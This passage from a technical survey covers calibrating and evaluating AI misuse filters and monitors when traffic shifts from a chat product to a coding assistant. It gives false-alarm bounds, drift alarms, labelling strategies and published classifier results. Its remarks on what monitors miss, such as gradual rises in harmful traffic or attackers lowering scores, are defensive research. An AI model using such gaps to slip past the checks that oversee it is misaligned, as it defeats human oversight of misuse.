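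| PU learning weighted for covariate shift (Sakai and Shimizu) | Source positives, traffic from both domains, source prevalence | Each request's chance of being harmful | New product, only where its requests overlap with the old one's |
| AUC under covariate shift (Kumagai and colleagues) | Source positives, traffic from both domains | Each request's chance of being harmful | New product, only where its requests overlap with the old one's |
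| Weighting for any type of shift (Kumagai and colleagues) | Positives and traffic from both domains | No particular factor | Either, if the target positives are representative and the source has similar requests |
| Open-set label shift (Garg and colleagues) | Source positives and negatives, target traffic | The look of every known class | New attacks, to isolate a large unfamiliar group but not to label it |
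| PU domain adaptation (Sonntag and colleagues) | Source positives and negatives, a few target positives, target traffic, target prevalence | The meaning of the aligned features | New product, though the prevalence gap undermines the alignment |
| Heterogeneous version (Mori and colleagues) | Source positives, target traffic, some shared features | The harmful class, after translation | New product with different input features |

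## Limiting false alarms without labelled benign requests

Most of the methods so far produce a score or a ranking, and the deployer still has to choose a threshold. Companies often have a rough idea of how many false alarms they can tolerate, so they could fix a maximum false positive rate (FPR) and catch as many harmful requests as possible within it. This is Neyman–Pearson classification:

maximise recall, subject to FPR ≤ α

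where α is the cap, for example 0.05%.

If both classes' distributions were known, the solution by the Neyman–Pearson lemma would be to flag a request when its likelihood ratio, P(x∣y = 1) / P(x∣y = 0), is at least λ, with λ chosen so that the FPR is exactly α. Unlike the threshold in the earlier cost rule, λ does not depend on the prevalence of harmful requests.

### Thresholds from labelled benign requests

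Choosing the lowest threshold that flags at most a share α of a sample of labelled benign requests does not reliably keep the true false positive rate (FPR) below α. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this method on 1,000 simulated datasets with a cap of 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true FPR below 5%, because a sample is about as likely to understate the FPR as to overstate it. Cross-validation did no better.

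Their remedy works with any scoring method. It holds n benign requests out of training, sorts their scores from lowest to highest and puts the threshold at the kth score, where k is the smallest number for which

Σ from j = k to n of C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j) ≤ δ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The sum is an upper limit on the probability that the true FPR exceeds α, and δ is the risk the deployer accepts, such as 5%. With 10,000 held-out requests and a cap of 0.1%, the obvious method allows ten of them to score above the threshold, while this one allows only four.

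If the sample is too small, even a threshold at the highest benign score is not safe enough. The minimum is

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For δ = 5%, this requires 59 benign requests to cap the false-alarm rate at 5%, 2,995 to cap it at 0.1% and 5,990 to cap it at 0.05%. The requests must be drawn independently from the benign traffic that the filter will face, so benign chat requests don't qualify when the filter is moving to a coding assistant.

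### If only the harmful requests change

Some transfer methods need no new benign labels because they assume that benign requests have the same distribution in both domains. Kalan and Kpotufe (2023) study this case in *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning*, including when the target domain has no labelled harmful requests.

The source's harmful requests can yield the best possible filter for the target even if they look very different from the target's. For example, suppose a measurement averages 0 for benign requests, 2 for the source's harmful requests and 5 for the target's, with the same bell-shaped spread in each group. A classifier that minimised errors on balanced data would put its cut-off at 1 in the source and 2.5 in the target. Under a cap on the false positive rate, the best cut-off is the same in both, because it depends only on the benign distribution. More generally,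 the source is sufficient if its likelihood ratio ranks requests in the same order as the target's. The order can change if, for example, the target's harmful requests are more tightly clustered.

The source data may not determine whether a classifier should flag or pass kinds of attack that are absent from it. Kalan and Kpotufe deal with this by considering only classifiers that flag everything outside the range of benign requests. This is reasonable when an existing product faces new attackers. But if the benign examples came from chat and the filter ran on a coding assistant, it would flag a lot of ordinary code.

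They also derive how fast a filter can learn. Up to a constant factor, the lowest excess miss rate that any method can guarantee is

min{Δ + (d/n_S)^(1/(2ρ)), (d/n_T)^(1/2)}

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of labelled harmful requests from the source and the target, and d measures the complexity of the available classifiers. Δ is the excess miss rate that would remain even with unlimited source data. The transfer exponent ρ, which is at least 1, describes how well source examples reveal the boundary that matters in the target. If Δ = 0 and ρ = 1, a source example is worth as much as a target example. If Δ = 0, ρ = 2 and d = 10, then 100,000 source examples are worth only about 1,000 target examples.

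A simple rule nearly achieves this rate without requiring the deployer to know Δ or ρ. The deployer trains one classifier on the source's harmful requests and another on the target's, both under the cap, and uses the source-trained one unless it misses clearly more of the labelled target attacks than the other does.

The accompanying guarantee on false alarms is too loose for a misuse filter. It limits the FPR to α + ε, where

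ε = √(128 × [d ln n₀ + ln(8/δ)] / n₀)

and n₀ is the number of labelled benign requests. With a million of them, δ = 5% and d = 3, the smallest value that the theorem covers, ε is 7.7 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.05 points would take about 40 billion. The method of Tong and colleagues needs only 5,990 for a cap of 0.05% because it fixes the scores before it looks at the held-out requests, whereas this theorem has to cover every classifier that training might choose. A deployer with suitable benign data could therefore train with a transfer method and set the threshold separately.

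Kalan, Neugut and Kpotufe (2025), in *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection*, turn the theory into a practical algorithm that uses smooth losses instead of error counts. The algorithm minimises the loss on the source's harmful examples under two constraints: the loss on benign examples must stay near the cap, and the loss on any labelled harmful target examples must stay close to the lowest achievable. The second constraint protects against a misleading source, but it has no effect if there are no labelled harmful target examples. The source alone then determines how the filter recognises harm. In tests on predicting heavy rain and loan defaults, the algorithm did better with informative sources and no worse with uninformative ones.

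Like the methods of Hammoudeh and Lowd, both results suit a product whose harmful requests have changed but whose benign requests have not. If the product moved from chat to coding, the cap would limit the FPR on chat requests, such as recipes and essay feedback, but leave the FPR on coding requests, such as stack traces, almost unconstrained.

### If both classes change

Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, drop the assumption that benign requests stay the same. Their algorithm first uses the source's benign examples to exclude classifiers likely to exceed the cap in the target. It then uses the source's harmful examples to choose among the rest. With high probability,

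target FPR ≤ min{α + 2ε_T, φ(α′ + 2ε_S)}

The slack ε_T is a constant divided by √n, where n is the number of labelled benign requests from the target, and ε_S is defined the same way for the source. The source cap α′ equals α or a higher value that the algorithm estimates. φ(c) is the highest target FPR among available classifiers whose source FPR is at most c, with both rates measured by a smooth loss.

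The first limit is infinite without labelled benign requests from the target. The theorem also requires ε_T ≤ 7α/16. Even with the smallest constants its definitions allow, capping the false-alarm rate at 0.1% with 95% confidence would require about 210 million labelled benign requests.

The second limit has no term for the target sample size, but nobody can calculate φ without knowing how the two products' benign requests differ. In the running example, φ could be close to 100%. A filter that flags all code has a very low FPR in a chat product where hardly anyone pastes code, but it would flag most of the coding assistant's traffic.

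For a 10% cap on the FPR, the theorem requires more than 20,000 benign target examples, but the algorithm worked in experiments with far fewer. Kalan and colleagues used it to predict heavy rain, with 40 labelled target examples per class and between 50 and 950 per class from another location. When the source was informative, the FPR stayed close to 10%, and the algorithm did better on both kinds of error than training on the target examples alone. The theorem does not apply to so few target examples, so these results are evidence about rainfall data more than support for the guarantee. A deployer with no benign labels still cannot run the algorithm.

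### A limit from the flag rate

Unlabelled traffic provides a cruder limit that holds however the domains differ. It follows from the flag-rate formula:

flag rate = π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR

The first term cannot be negative, so

FPR ≤ flag rate / (1 − π)

The deployer only needs to be confident that π is below some value, and doesn't need to estimate it. If at most 1% of requests are harmful, the FPR is at most 1.01 times the flag rate. If at most 10% are harmful, it is at most 1.11 times the flag rate. This limit doesn't depend on a small difference between two rates, as the earlier prevalence estimates do. Apart from sampling error, it may overstate the FPR but never understates it.

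The limit gets closer to the true FPR as harmful requests become rarer. In the table, the filter has a recall of 90% and a true FPR of 0.05%.

| Prevalence | Flag rate | Upper limit on the FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.051% | 0.051% |
| 0.01% | 0.059% | 0.059% |
| 0.1% | 0.140% | 0.140% |
| 1% | 0.950% | 0.959% |

To enforce a cap, the deployer raises the threshold until the flag rate is at most (1 − π) × α. Correct flags also count toward this limit. For example, at a prevalence of 0.1%, a filter that flags only 0.05% of requests cannot have a recall above 50%, even if every flag is correct. The approach therefore works best when the cap is well above the prevalence, as it probably would be for requests about biological weapons.

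Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, analyse a closely related method. It compares each new request with n reference requests and computes a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of reference requests that score at least as high) / (1 + n)

The filter flags the request if p ≤ α. If the reference requests are all benign and come from the same distribution as the product's benign traffic, the FPR is at most α on average over possible reference sets. Ordinary traffic also contains a few harmful requests. With n₁ harmful and n₀ benign requests in the reference set, their result amounts to

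FPR ≤ α − [n₁ / (n₀ + 1)] × (recall − α)

where recall is the average share of the hidden harmful requests that score above the threshold. Apart from a small correction for sample size, this is the flag-rate formula rearranged. If a million reference requests include 1,000 harmful ones, the cap is 0.1% and recall is 60%, about 1,000 reference requests score above the threshold. Of these, 600 are harmful and 400 benign, so the FPR is 0.04%.

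The cap therefore holds whenever recall is above α, which only means that the filter flags harmful requests more often than it flags requests in general. The deployer does not need an upper limit on π. The assumption about recall could fail if attackers have learned to make harmful requests score lower than ordinary ones.

Across nine datasets, Bashari and colleagues found that contaminated reference sets generally kept the FPR below the cap but caused the detector to miss more outliers. Deleting the highest-scoring reference examples pushed the FPR above the cap because it also removed unusual but legitimate examples. In a coding assistant, many of these legitimate examples would be hard negatives. Bashari and colleagues instead propose having people label only the highest-scoring examples and delete the confirmed outliers. In the example above, reviewers could check the top 1,000 requests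 and remove the 600 harmful ones. The deployer could then lower the threshold until about 1,000 of the remaining requests scored above it. With this method, the guarantee on the FPR is approximate.

### Choosing which requests to flag

Filters that meet the same limit on the flag rate can differ in recall. Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, looks for the filter with the highest recall. The method uses labelled source data to estimate each request's probability of harm, scores the unlabelled target traffic and flags the top share α. It requires neither the prevalence of harmful requests in the target domain nor density ratios.

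Scott proves that, with enough data and some technical conditions, this gives the highest recall possible at that flag rate under two main assumptions. A request's probability of being harmful in the target must rise strictly with its probability of being harmful in the source, and every kind of request that occurs in the target must also be possible in the source. The first assumption covers both covariate shift and label shift. It also allows more complicated changes. For example, requests that were 20% and 10% likely to be harmful could become 3% and 1% likely.

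Scott's result is compatible with the impossibility results of Ben-David and colleagues. It compares a filter only with the best filter at the same flag rate, which may itself miss most attacks, and the proof concerns what happens as the samples grow without limit.

Neither assumption fits the move to a coding assistant well. If a request to scan ports is 5% likely to be harmful in chat and 0.1% likely in the coding assistant, while a request for ransomware disguised as a backup tool is 2% likely in both, their ranking reverses. A filter that used the chat ranking would use up its limited flags on port scans. Exploit code violates the second assumption because it never occurred in the chat data. These failures reduce recall, but the cap on false alarms still holds because the deployer measures the flag rate directly on the new traffic.

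### How much traffic is enough

If a filter with a fixed threshold flags none of 3,000 independent requests, the deployer can be 95% confident that its flag rate is below about 0.1%, because 0.999^3,000 is about 5%. This is the same arithmetic as for labelled benign requests, but nobody has to read the requests. Larger samples allow some flags:

| Flags observed | Requests needed to show a flag rate below 0.1% | Requests needed to show a flag rate below 0.05% |
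|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 9,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 | 34,000 |
| 100 | 118,000 | 236,000 |

If the deployer chooses the threshold from the same sample, Tong and colleagues' formula gives the necessary safety margin, with the flag rate in place of the FPR.

A sample with no flags may mean that a filter is missing harmful requests, since a filter that never flags anything always passes the test. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the filter with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 0.05% would flag about four of every 3,000 requests, and it would flag none in only about 1.5% of samples of that size.

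Correlated requests weaken the result considerably, as they do for labelled samples. With 20 requests per client and a correlation of 0.5, seeing no flags in 3,000 requests shows only that the flag rate is below about 1%. In the extreme case based on *ServeGen*, where each client's requests are all alike, this upper limit is about 8% however large the sample. The limit also applies only to the period and clients sampled. Leong recommends sampling at the boundaries between sessions, which may reduce the correlation but doesn't ensure that the requests are independent.

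This approach doesn't guarantee a minimum recall. It also doesn't usefully protect users whose benign requests look most like attacks, because the FPR is an average over all benign requests. If these requests make up 0.5% of traffic, a classifier with a flag rate of 0.1% could still flag one in five of them.

A deployer can calculate a separate flag rate for any group that can be identified without harm labels, such as security-related requests. In the earlier covariate shift example, 2% of these requests were harmful and the filter flagged 5% of the benign ones. With a recall of 90%, the group's flag rate would be 6.7%, so its FPR could be at most about 6.8%. A deployer can't do this for hard negatives, because only a label separates them from the attacks they resemble.

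### Flag rates at Anthropic

Anthropic uses flag rates this way for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several filters so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat. WildChat has no labels for this kind of harm, but it presumably contains so few weapons requests that nearly all the flags are false alarms.

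In production, Anthropic found that a system that judges requests and responses separately refused 0.073% of requests, while one that judges each response together with its request refused 0.038%. Both systems had the same target rate on WildChat, so these public conversations predicted the production rate to within a factor of about three but did not predict which system would refuse more. Different traffic may explain some of the gap, since the two systems protected different models in Anthropic's other tests.

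The final system has two stages. A probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a fine-tuned language model, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system refuses. Between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026, the company ran the system on live traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the existing safeguards. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The probe can be wrong about most of the exchanges it flags because the second stage checks them before the system refuses any.

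The company had reported a refusal rate of 0.38% for an earlier version, but Cunningham and colleagues' implementation of that earlier design had already reached 0.073%. The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% therefore overstates the benefit of the two-stage design.

The flag rate differs from the FPR because it includes correct flags and its denominator includes harmful requests. For weapons, the two are probably almost equal. If one request in a million seeks help with such a weapon, a flag rate of 0.05% produces 500 flags per million requests, of which at most one is correct. For a cyber filter at a prevalence of 0.1%, the same flag rate could mean an FPR of 0.05% and a recall near zero, or an FPR of zero and a recall of 50%.

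The average flag rate also doesn't show who receives the false alarms. When every filter was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the fine-tuned language models did. A company that tuned its filters only by overall flag rate would miss this difference, which would affect chemists and biologists.

### Alarms for changes in the traffic

Since a threshold is only as good as the traffic used to set it, a deployer needs to know when that traffic has changed. Leong tested an alarm that needs no labels. It keeps the most recent 100 or 200 scores from a safety classifier and compares them with a fixed reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

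D = the largest value, over all scores s, of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. The alarm sounds when D exceeds a limit. Leong set this limit at the 97th percentile of the highest D values from 50 unchanged streams.

The main experiment had 800 runs, covering four classifiers and five kinds of change, including paraphrased prompts and known jailbreaks. Each run had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 from a changed source. The alarm succeeded in 694 runs (86.8%), meaning that it sounded after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream without one. It eventually sounded in all 800 runs, so every failure was a false alarm. With the shorter window, it took about 40 prompts on average to respond.

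Leong calibrated the alarm for one classifier on uniform benign traffic, then ran it on a benign mixture that included general chat, creative writing and code. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture brought it down to 2.6%. The mixture was easier than real traffic, because Leong had removed every prompt that the classifier scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts. Only about 2% of what remained was code.

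Leong cautions that the experiment measures whether the alarm detects changed scores, not lost accuracy. The changed prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts benign, so the alarm was responding partly to a much larger share of harmful prompts. In a separate simulation, changed prompts had to make up at least 20% of the traffic for the alarm to detect them 80% of the time.

The alarm would miss realistic changes in misuse. If harmful requests rose from 0.1% to 1% of traffic, D would change by at most 0.009, but the alarm's limit in one of Leong's tests was between 0.19 and 0.29, depending on the reference sample. The alarm would also miss a change in who sends port-scanning requests, because the requests and their scores would stay the same. It would almost certainly sound on the move from chat to coding, but the deployer already knows about that change.

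After an alarm, Leong's system uses conformal prediction to produce a set of plausible labels for each request, and abstains unless the set contains exactly one label. It aims for 90% of the sets to contain the correct label. After a change, the system reweights its calibration examples by estimated density ratios, the step that collapsed for three of the four classifiers. For the fourth, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, paraphrasing reduced the share of sets containing the correct label from 91% to 39.5%, and reweighting raised it to 78.5%. For the other three, reweighting raised the share by at most 10 percentage points under any of the three changes tested, unless Leong first compressed their representations.

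These figures do not show that the adaptation reduces false alarms. The calibration examples were all benign and the later ones all harmful, so the recovery only means that the prediction sets for more harmful prompts included "harmful" again. A system that returned both labels for every request would score 100%, and Leong did not measure how large the sets were or how often the system abstained. The calibration sample of 300 is also too small to enforce a strict cap on false alarms. With n reference requests, the lowest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a cap of 0.05% requires at least 1,999 of them.

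## Collecting labels in the new domain and measuring missed harm

The methods so far try to make up for missing labels, but once the coding assistant has users, a company could collect some. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, 1,000 random requests contain about 999 benign ones, and a few trained reviewers could probably label that many in a week.

### What random labels provide

Reviewers can measure the false positive rate (FPR) by reading only the flagged requests in a random sample, because only flagged requests can be false positives. Suppose the filter flags 140 of 100,000 random requests, and reviewers find that 50 of the 140 are benign. Nearly all of the 100,000 requests are benign, so the FPR is about 0.05%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04% to 0.07% if the requests are independent. From the flag rate alone, reviewers could conclude only that the FPR is at most about 0.14%.

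Random labels are much less useful for improving the filter because they include few harmful requests or hard negatives (benign requests that resemble attacks). Most of the 999 benign requests are stack traces and routine questions that the filter already passes. If hard negatives make up 0.5% of traffic, the sample contains about five of them. It contains one harmful request on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none.

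This is a good objection to elaborate adaptation when the product is large and staff may read its traffic. It doesn't apply before launch, when there is nothing to label, and it is weaker where privacy rules restrict who may read requests. Markov and colleagues masked personal information in OpenAI's traffic before using it, and could not release their production test set for privacy and legal reasons.

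Labelling is also harder across many small deployments. Suppose a company sells the assistant to 500 businesses, each with its own rules and 20,000 requests a month. At the rates above, each business would have about ten false alarms and 18 correct flags a month. Reviewers would have to read 14,000 flagged requests a month to cover them all, and would still get only a rough estimate of any one business's FPR.

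### Choosing which requests to label

Active learning uses the current classifier to choose which examples people label next. OpenAI used it in 2022 to find rare kinds of harmful text for its moderation filter. It scored a large random sample of traffic with the latest version of the filter, then picked some examples at random, some from texts that scored above a threshold, and some from texts with scores near 0.5, where the filter was least certain.

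Markov and colleagues compared this strategy with purely random selection, starting both with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, they trained a filter, scored 500,000 production samples, chose about 2,000 to label and added these to the training set. About 40% of the actively chosen samples were undesired in at least one category, compared with 3.4% of the random ones.

| Category | Random selection | Active learning | Ratio |
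|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |

The 40% figure mostly reflects sexual content, the most common category. The rare categories are a better guide to misuse. At these rates, 6,000 random labels would include about two examples of threatening hate and five of self-harm, while 6,000 chosen by active learning would include about 40 and 110. Active learning also improved the filter more than random sampling did in every category. If it helped as much with a coding assistant, 2,000 labels would include about 40 harmful requests instead of two.

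Selecting requests that score high or near 0.5 also finds hard negatives, which are benign requests the filter confuses with attacks. But it finds few harmful requests that the filter confidently passes, because those can enter only through the random part of the sample, where they are very rare. Harmful requests are also heavily overrepresented in the sample, so the company can estimate their prevalence from it only if it records each request's chance of selection and corrects for it.

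Label quality is also hard to check when harmful examples are rare, because an annotator who marked everything benign would nearly always agree with a careful auditor. For each category, Markov and colleagues therefore audited ten examples that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the filter scored above 50%. To find other mistakes, they split the training data in two, trained a filter on each half and looked for labels that differed from the predictions of the filter trained on the other half. When more than 30% of the labels in an audited batch of these mismatches were wrong, annotators relabelled every mismatched example.

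### Labels from a language model

Language models can now produce most of the labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest tracks the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. Switching from human reviewers to a language model cut the cost of labelling more than tenfold, at comparable quality.

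The Iris Cyber Probe applies model-made labels to misuse on a much larger scale. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues trained it to read the activations of Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. The training data were traces (records of whole sessions in which a model used tools) from automated attack exercises, real deployments and outside vendors.

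A language model divided each trace into chunks, each holding a distinct request, action or explanation. For each chunk, it then answered a fixed series of questions about the cyber policy. Where an answer was uncertain, it moved to more specific questions or followed both branches, and it labelled the chunk only if every branch led to the same verdict. This produced more than a million labelled training chunks, and accuracy was still improving at that size.

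Alfano and colleagues set thresholds so that each monitor flagged at most 5% of benign validation traces. The probe then detected 93.1% of harmful test chunks. A text monitor, in which the language model Kimi K3 read each chunk with the policy in its prompt, detected 72.7%. With a limit of 1%, the probe detected 65.0% and the text monitor 27.7%.

The gap is much smaller for whole traces. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 94.1% of harmful traces and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%, so the probe's advantage was mostly in locating the harm within a trace. The same labelling procedure produced the training and test labels, which may favour a probe trained to imitate it. On a separate set of single requests about cybersecurity, with labels from another source, the probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of benign ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%.

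The 5% limit on false positives was applied to benign validation traces that were deliberately difficult. On 3,217 benign sessions from real coding work, the same threshold flagged only 0.56%, and the stricter one flagged 0.09%. Even at 0.56%, if one session in 1,000 is harmful and the probe catches 94% of those, only about 14% of flagged sessions are harmful.

The false alarm rate also varied with the source of the traces, even at the same threshold. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 2.5% of benign synthetic traces, 6.9% of benign deployment traces and 19.3% of benign traces from the security company Gray Swan, though the last figure has a standard error of nearly nine percentage points.

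Real traffic was valuable as training data even when a model supplied the labels, because training on synthetic traces alone did not prepare the probe for the other sources. Alfano and colleagues measured how well the probe ranked chunks at FPRs of up to 10%, on a scale where chance scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A probe trained only on synthetic data scored 0.698 on deployment and vendor traces. Training on a similar number of chunks from all the sources raised this to 0.836, and lowered the score on synthetic traces only from 0.937 to 0.930.

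Alfano and colleagues leave open whether the probe transfers to other deployed systems. The probe reads Beam's activations and implements one fixed policy, so a company using a different model would have to train a new probe.

### Errors that a labelling model passes on

A labelling model has its own recall and FPR, so the share of requests it labels harmful follows the flag-rate formula. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, a recall of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, and slightly more than half of the requests labelled harmful are benign. The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true prevalence with the same equation as Black Box Shift Estimation, but Dobi and colleagues estimate the recall and FPR by having people check labels from the traffic being measured. They suggest applying the correction once the labelling model's FPR reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

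The correction fixes the total but not the individual labels, so a filter trained on them still learns the mistakes. At Pinterest, the labelling model's false positives were mostly borderline posts, and mistakes concentrated in this way would do more damage than scattered ones. In a coding assistant, the equivalent would be port scans by administrators and other hard negatives, and more labels of the same kind would teach the filter to flag them more reliably.

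The damage is worse if the labelling model applies the source domain's policy to the target domain. If the chat product forbids exploit code but the target allows it, a labelling model that still has the chat policy in its prompt marks every request for such code as harmful. In the earlier example, that is 20,000 requests per million. A filter that learned these labels perfectly would have an FPR of about 2%, but a test set labelled by the same model would show no errors.

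Asking a second model to confirm the labels may not help, since it would be given the same policy, and models can share other mistakes too. Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, used two language models to label solutions to problems as written by people or AI, and accepted a label when both agreed. This was the most accurate system in the competition, but on short texts with few clues, both models sometimes gave the same wrong label.

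Condrey also entered a safety classification task in which the test texts were much shorter than the training texts and came in more than 15 languages. The F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of a classifier trained on the labelled data fell from 0.83 in validation to 0.45 in the test. Systems built around prompted language models scored 0.64 and 0.66. A general model may therefore label unfamiliar traffic better than the old filter, but those scores are too low to rely on its labels without checking them.

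A labelling model also misses harm. Alfano and colleagues read some of the chunks in otherwise harmful traces that their probe had flagged but the model had labelled harmless, and many did appear harmful. Scoring the probe against those labels counts such correct detections as false alarms. To find errors of either kind, people who know the new product's rules have to label a separate sample without seeing the model's labels.

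### Synthetic benign requests

Before launch, a company can have a language model write the benign requests it lacks. In 2022, OpenAI used synthetic text at this stage to build its first filter and train its annotators. To make the text more varied, it prompted GPT-3 with randomly chosen details such as the narrator, the kind of text and the quality of the writing.

Synthetic examples seem most useful for correcting a known mistake. An early version of OpenAI's filter treated the words "black women" as hateful. Markov and colleagues responded with templates that applied "selfish" or "foolish" to either a group of people or an object such as a blanket. The filter could no longer classify these sentences by the insult alone or by the word "black" alone. They credit this contrast for much of the improvement that synthetic data brought to hate detection.

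Similar pairs for a coding assistant could use "kill" to refer to a process in one request and a rival's server in the other. Pairs that differ only in a claim of permission are riskier, because a filter trained on them may learn to pass any request that mentions an authorised test, including one written by an attacker.

More data does not make up for poor labels. Markov and colleagues added twice as many synthetic examples as they had real ones, labelling each according to the prompt used to generate it, and the filter got worse. They suspect that errors in those labels harmed a model that already had good data. Shire and Kim's curated benign prompts had a different limitation. They nearly eliminated false alarms on similar prompts but barely reduced them on public ones.

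Cunningham and colleagues trained Anthropic's weapons filters on synthetic data but set the thresholds on real conversations. They recommend using targeted synthetic examples near the intended boundary and training data that better represents production traffic.

### Classifiers that read the policy

Some classifiers take the written policy as input at run time, so a company can change the policy by editing the text instead of retraining the classifier. This would be ideal for handling policy shift if the classifiers followed the text reliably.

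Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained such classifiers to judge records of what a language-model agent did. Some of their training examples come in pairs, which either keep the record and change a permission in the policy, or keep the policy and change what happened, such as whether the agent had authorisation. Training on these pairs penalises a classifier that judges the action without considering the policy.

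The table gives results on their own test set and on the earlier DynaBench, which accompanied the DynaGuard classifier and also tests user-written rules. The FPRs are calculated from the published precision and recall. Qwen3Guard has a fixed list of harms, but it was also given the policy.

| Classifier | Recall, AdaGuard's test | FPR, AdaGuard's test | Recall, DynaBench | FPR, DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
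| AdaGuard-8B | 82.2% | 3.2% | 74.9% | 21.4% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 73.0% | 44.8% | 68.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.8% | 41.6% | 74.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 26.2% | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.0% |

AdaGuard and DynaGuard each raised several times as many false alarms on the other's test as on their own. Giving the models a new policy therefore did not eliminate the problem of domain shift. Even AdaGuard's best FPR, 3.2%, would mean about 32,000 false alarms per million requests. However, both tests are probably harder than ordinary traffic, and many of DynaBench's rules concern style rather than harm.

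The classifiers may also be applying rules they learned in training. *LPG* (2026) tested this by deleting from each policy the rule that an unsafe example violated, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B gave that verdict in only 36% of cases. The general model Qwen3-4B did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. If a company deleted its ban on exploit code, such a filter might keep enforcing it.

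Exceptions cause further trouble. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations and asked models to list every rule the conversation broke. In the first policy, each rule stood alone. The second added exceptions and conditions, and the third had a similar structure but used invented terms.

| Model | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
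|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, reading the whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, judging one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These figures count only perfect lists, and the average conversation broke about six rules, so they understate how often a model would reach the right overall verdict. They also don't show how many false alarms ordinary traffic would produce. The kinds of mistake are more informative. With separate rules, models often matched a keyword without checking whether the speaker endorsed or denied the idea. When rules had exceptions, models often relied on a phrase that seemed to trigger one and ignored context that ruled it out. A ban on exploit code except for customers with a signed testing agreement is a rule of this kind.

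gpt-oss-safeguard did much better when it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions attached. This takes more computation, because a policy of 30 rules needs 30 judgements. Training on more policies has helped less broadly. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding written policies to a small classifier's training data raised its score from 64.8 to 70.3 on the benchmark those policies came from, but brought only minor gains on two others.

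Results from production look better. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system whose operators update its policy through configuration changes, and reports that it wrongly blocks less than 1% of interactions and wrongly allows less than 2%. The system also blocks requests outside an agent's intended purpose, which are presumably much more common than attacks. If 0.1% of interactions were misuse, a false positive rate of 1% would still make about nine in ten flags wrong.

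### Estimating missed harm

Reviewers can read the requests a filter flagged, but to find the harmful ones it missed, they have to search the traffic it passed, where harmful requests are much rarer.

Suppose that in every million requests, a filter catches 900 harmful ones and misses 100, so that 0.01% of unflagged requests are harmful. Reviewers who label 100,000 random unflagged requests would find about ten harmful ones. The table shows what they could conclude about recall from samples of different sizes, if each contained the expected number of harmful requests.

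| Unflagged requests labelled | Harmful requests found | Missed per million (95% interval) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 3 to 557 | 62% to 99.7% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 48 to 184 | 83% to 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 81 to 122 | 88% to 92% |

If reviewers find no harmful requests in a sample, they can give only an upper limit on the rate of missed harm. Meta reports the rarest violations this way in its published estimates of how often people see posts that break its rules. For weapons requests, an upper limit may be almost useless for estimating recall. If one request in a million is harmful, finding no harm in 100,000 labelled requests is still consistent with up to 30 missed requests per million, far more than the one that exists.

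A language model can do most of the reading. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would mark about 109 of the 100,000 unflagged requests as harmful, and people would need to check only those to find the nine that were. Checking removes the model's false positives but cannot recover the harmful requests it missed. If the filter was trained on the same model's labels, the two probably miss similar requests. If the model detected only five of the ten harmful requests the filter had missed, the company would estimate the filter's recall at about 95% instead of 90%.

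### Sampling by score band

Most missed requests probably score just below the threshold, so reviewers can save effort by sampling more heavily there. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, use score bands in this way to estimate prevalence at Pinterest:

estimated share harmful = Σ c_b × p_b

where c_b is the share of traffic in band b, which the company knows exactly, and p_b is the share of that band's labelled sample that is harmful. If the samples are independent, the variance of the estimate is Σ c_b² × Var(p_b).

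In the example below, a million unflagged requests include 100 harmful ones, 80 of which score in the top 1%. The last column shows how many requests each harmful request found in the banded sample represents.

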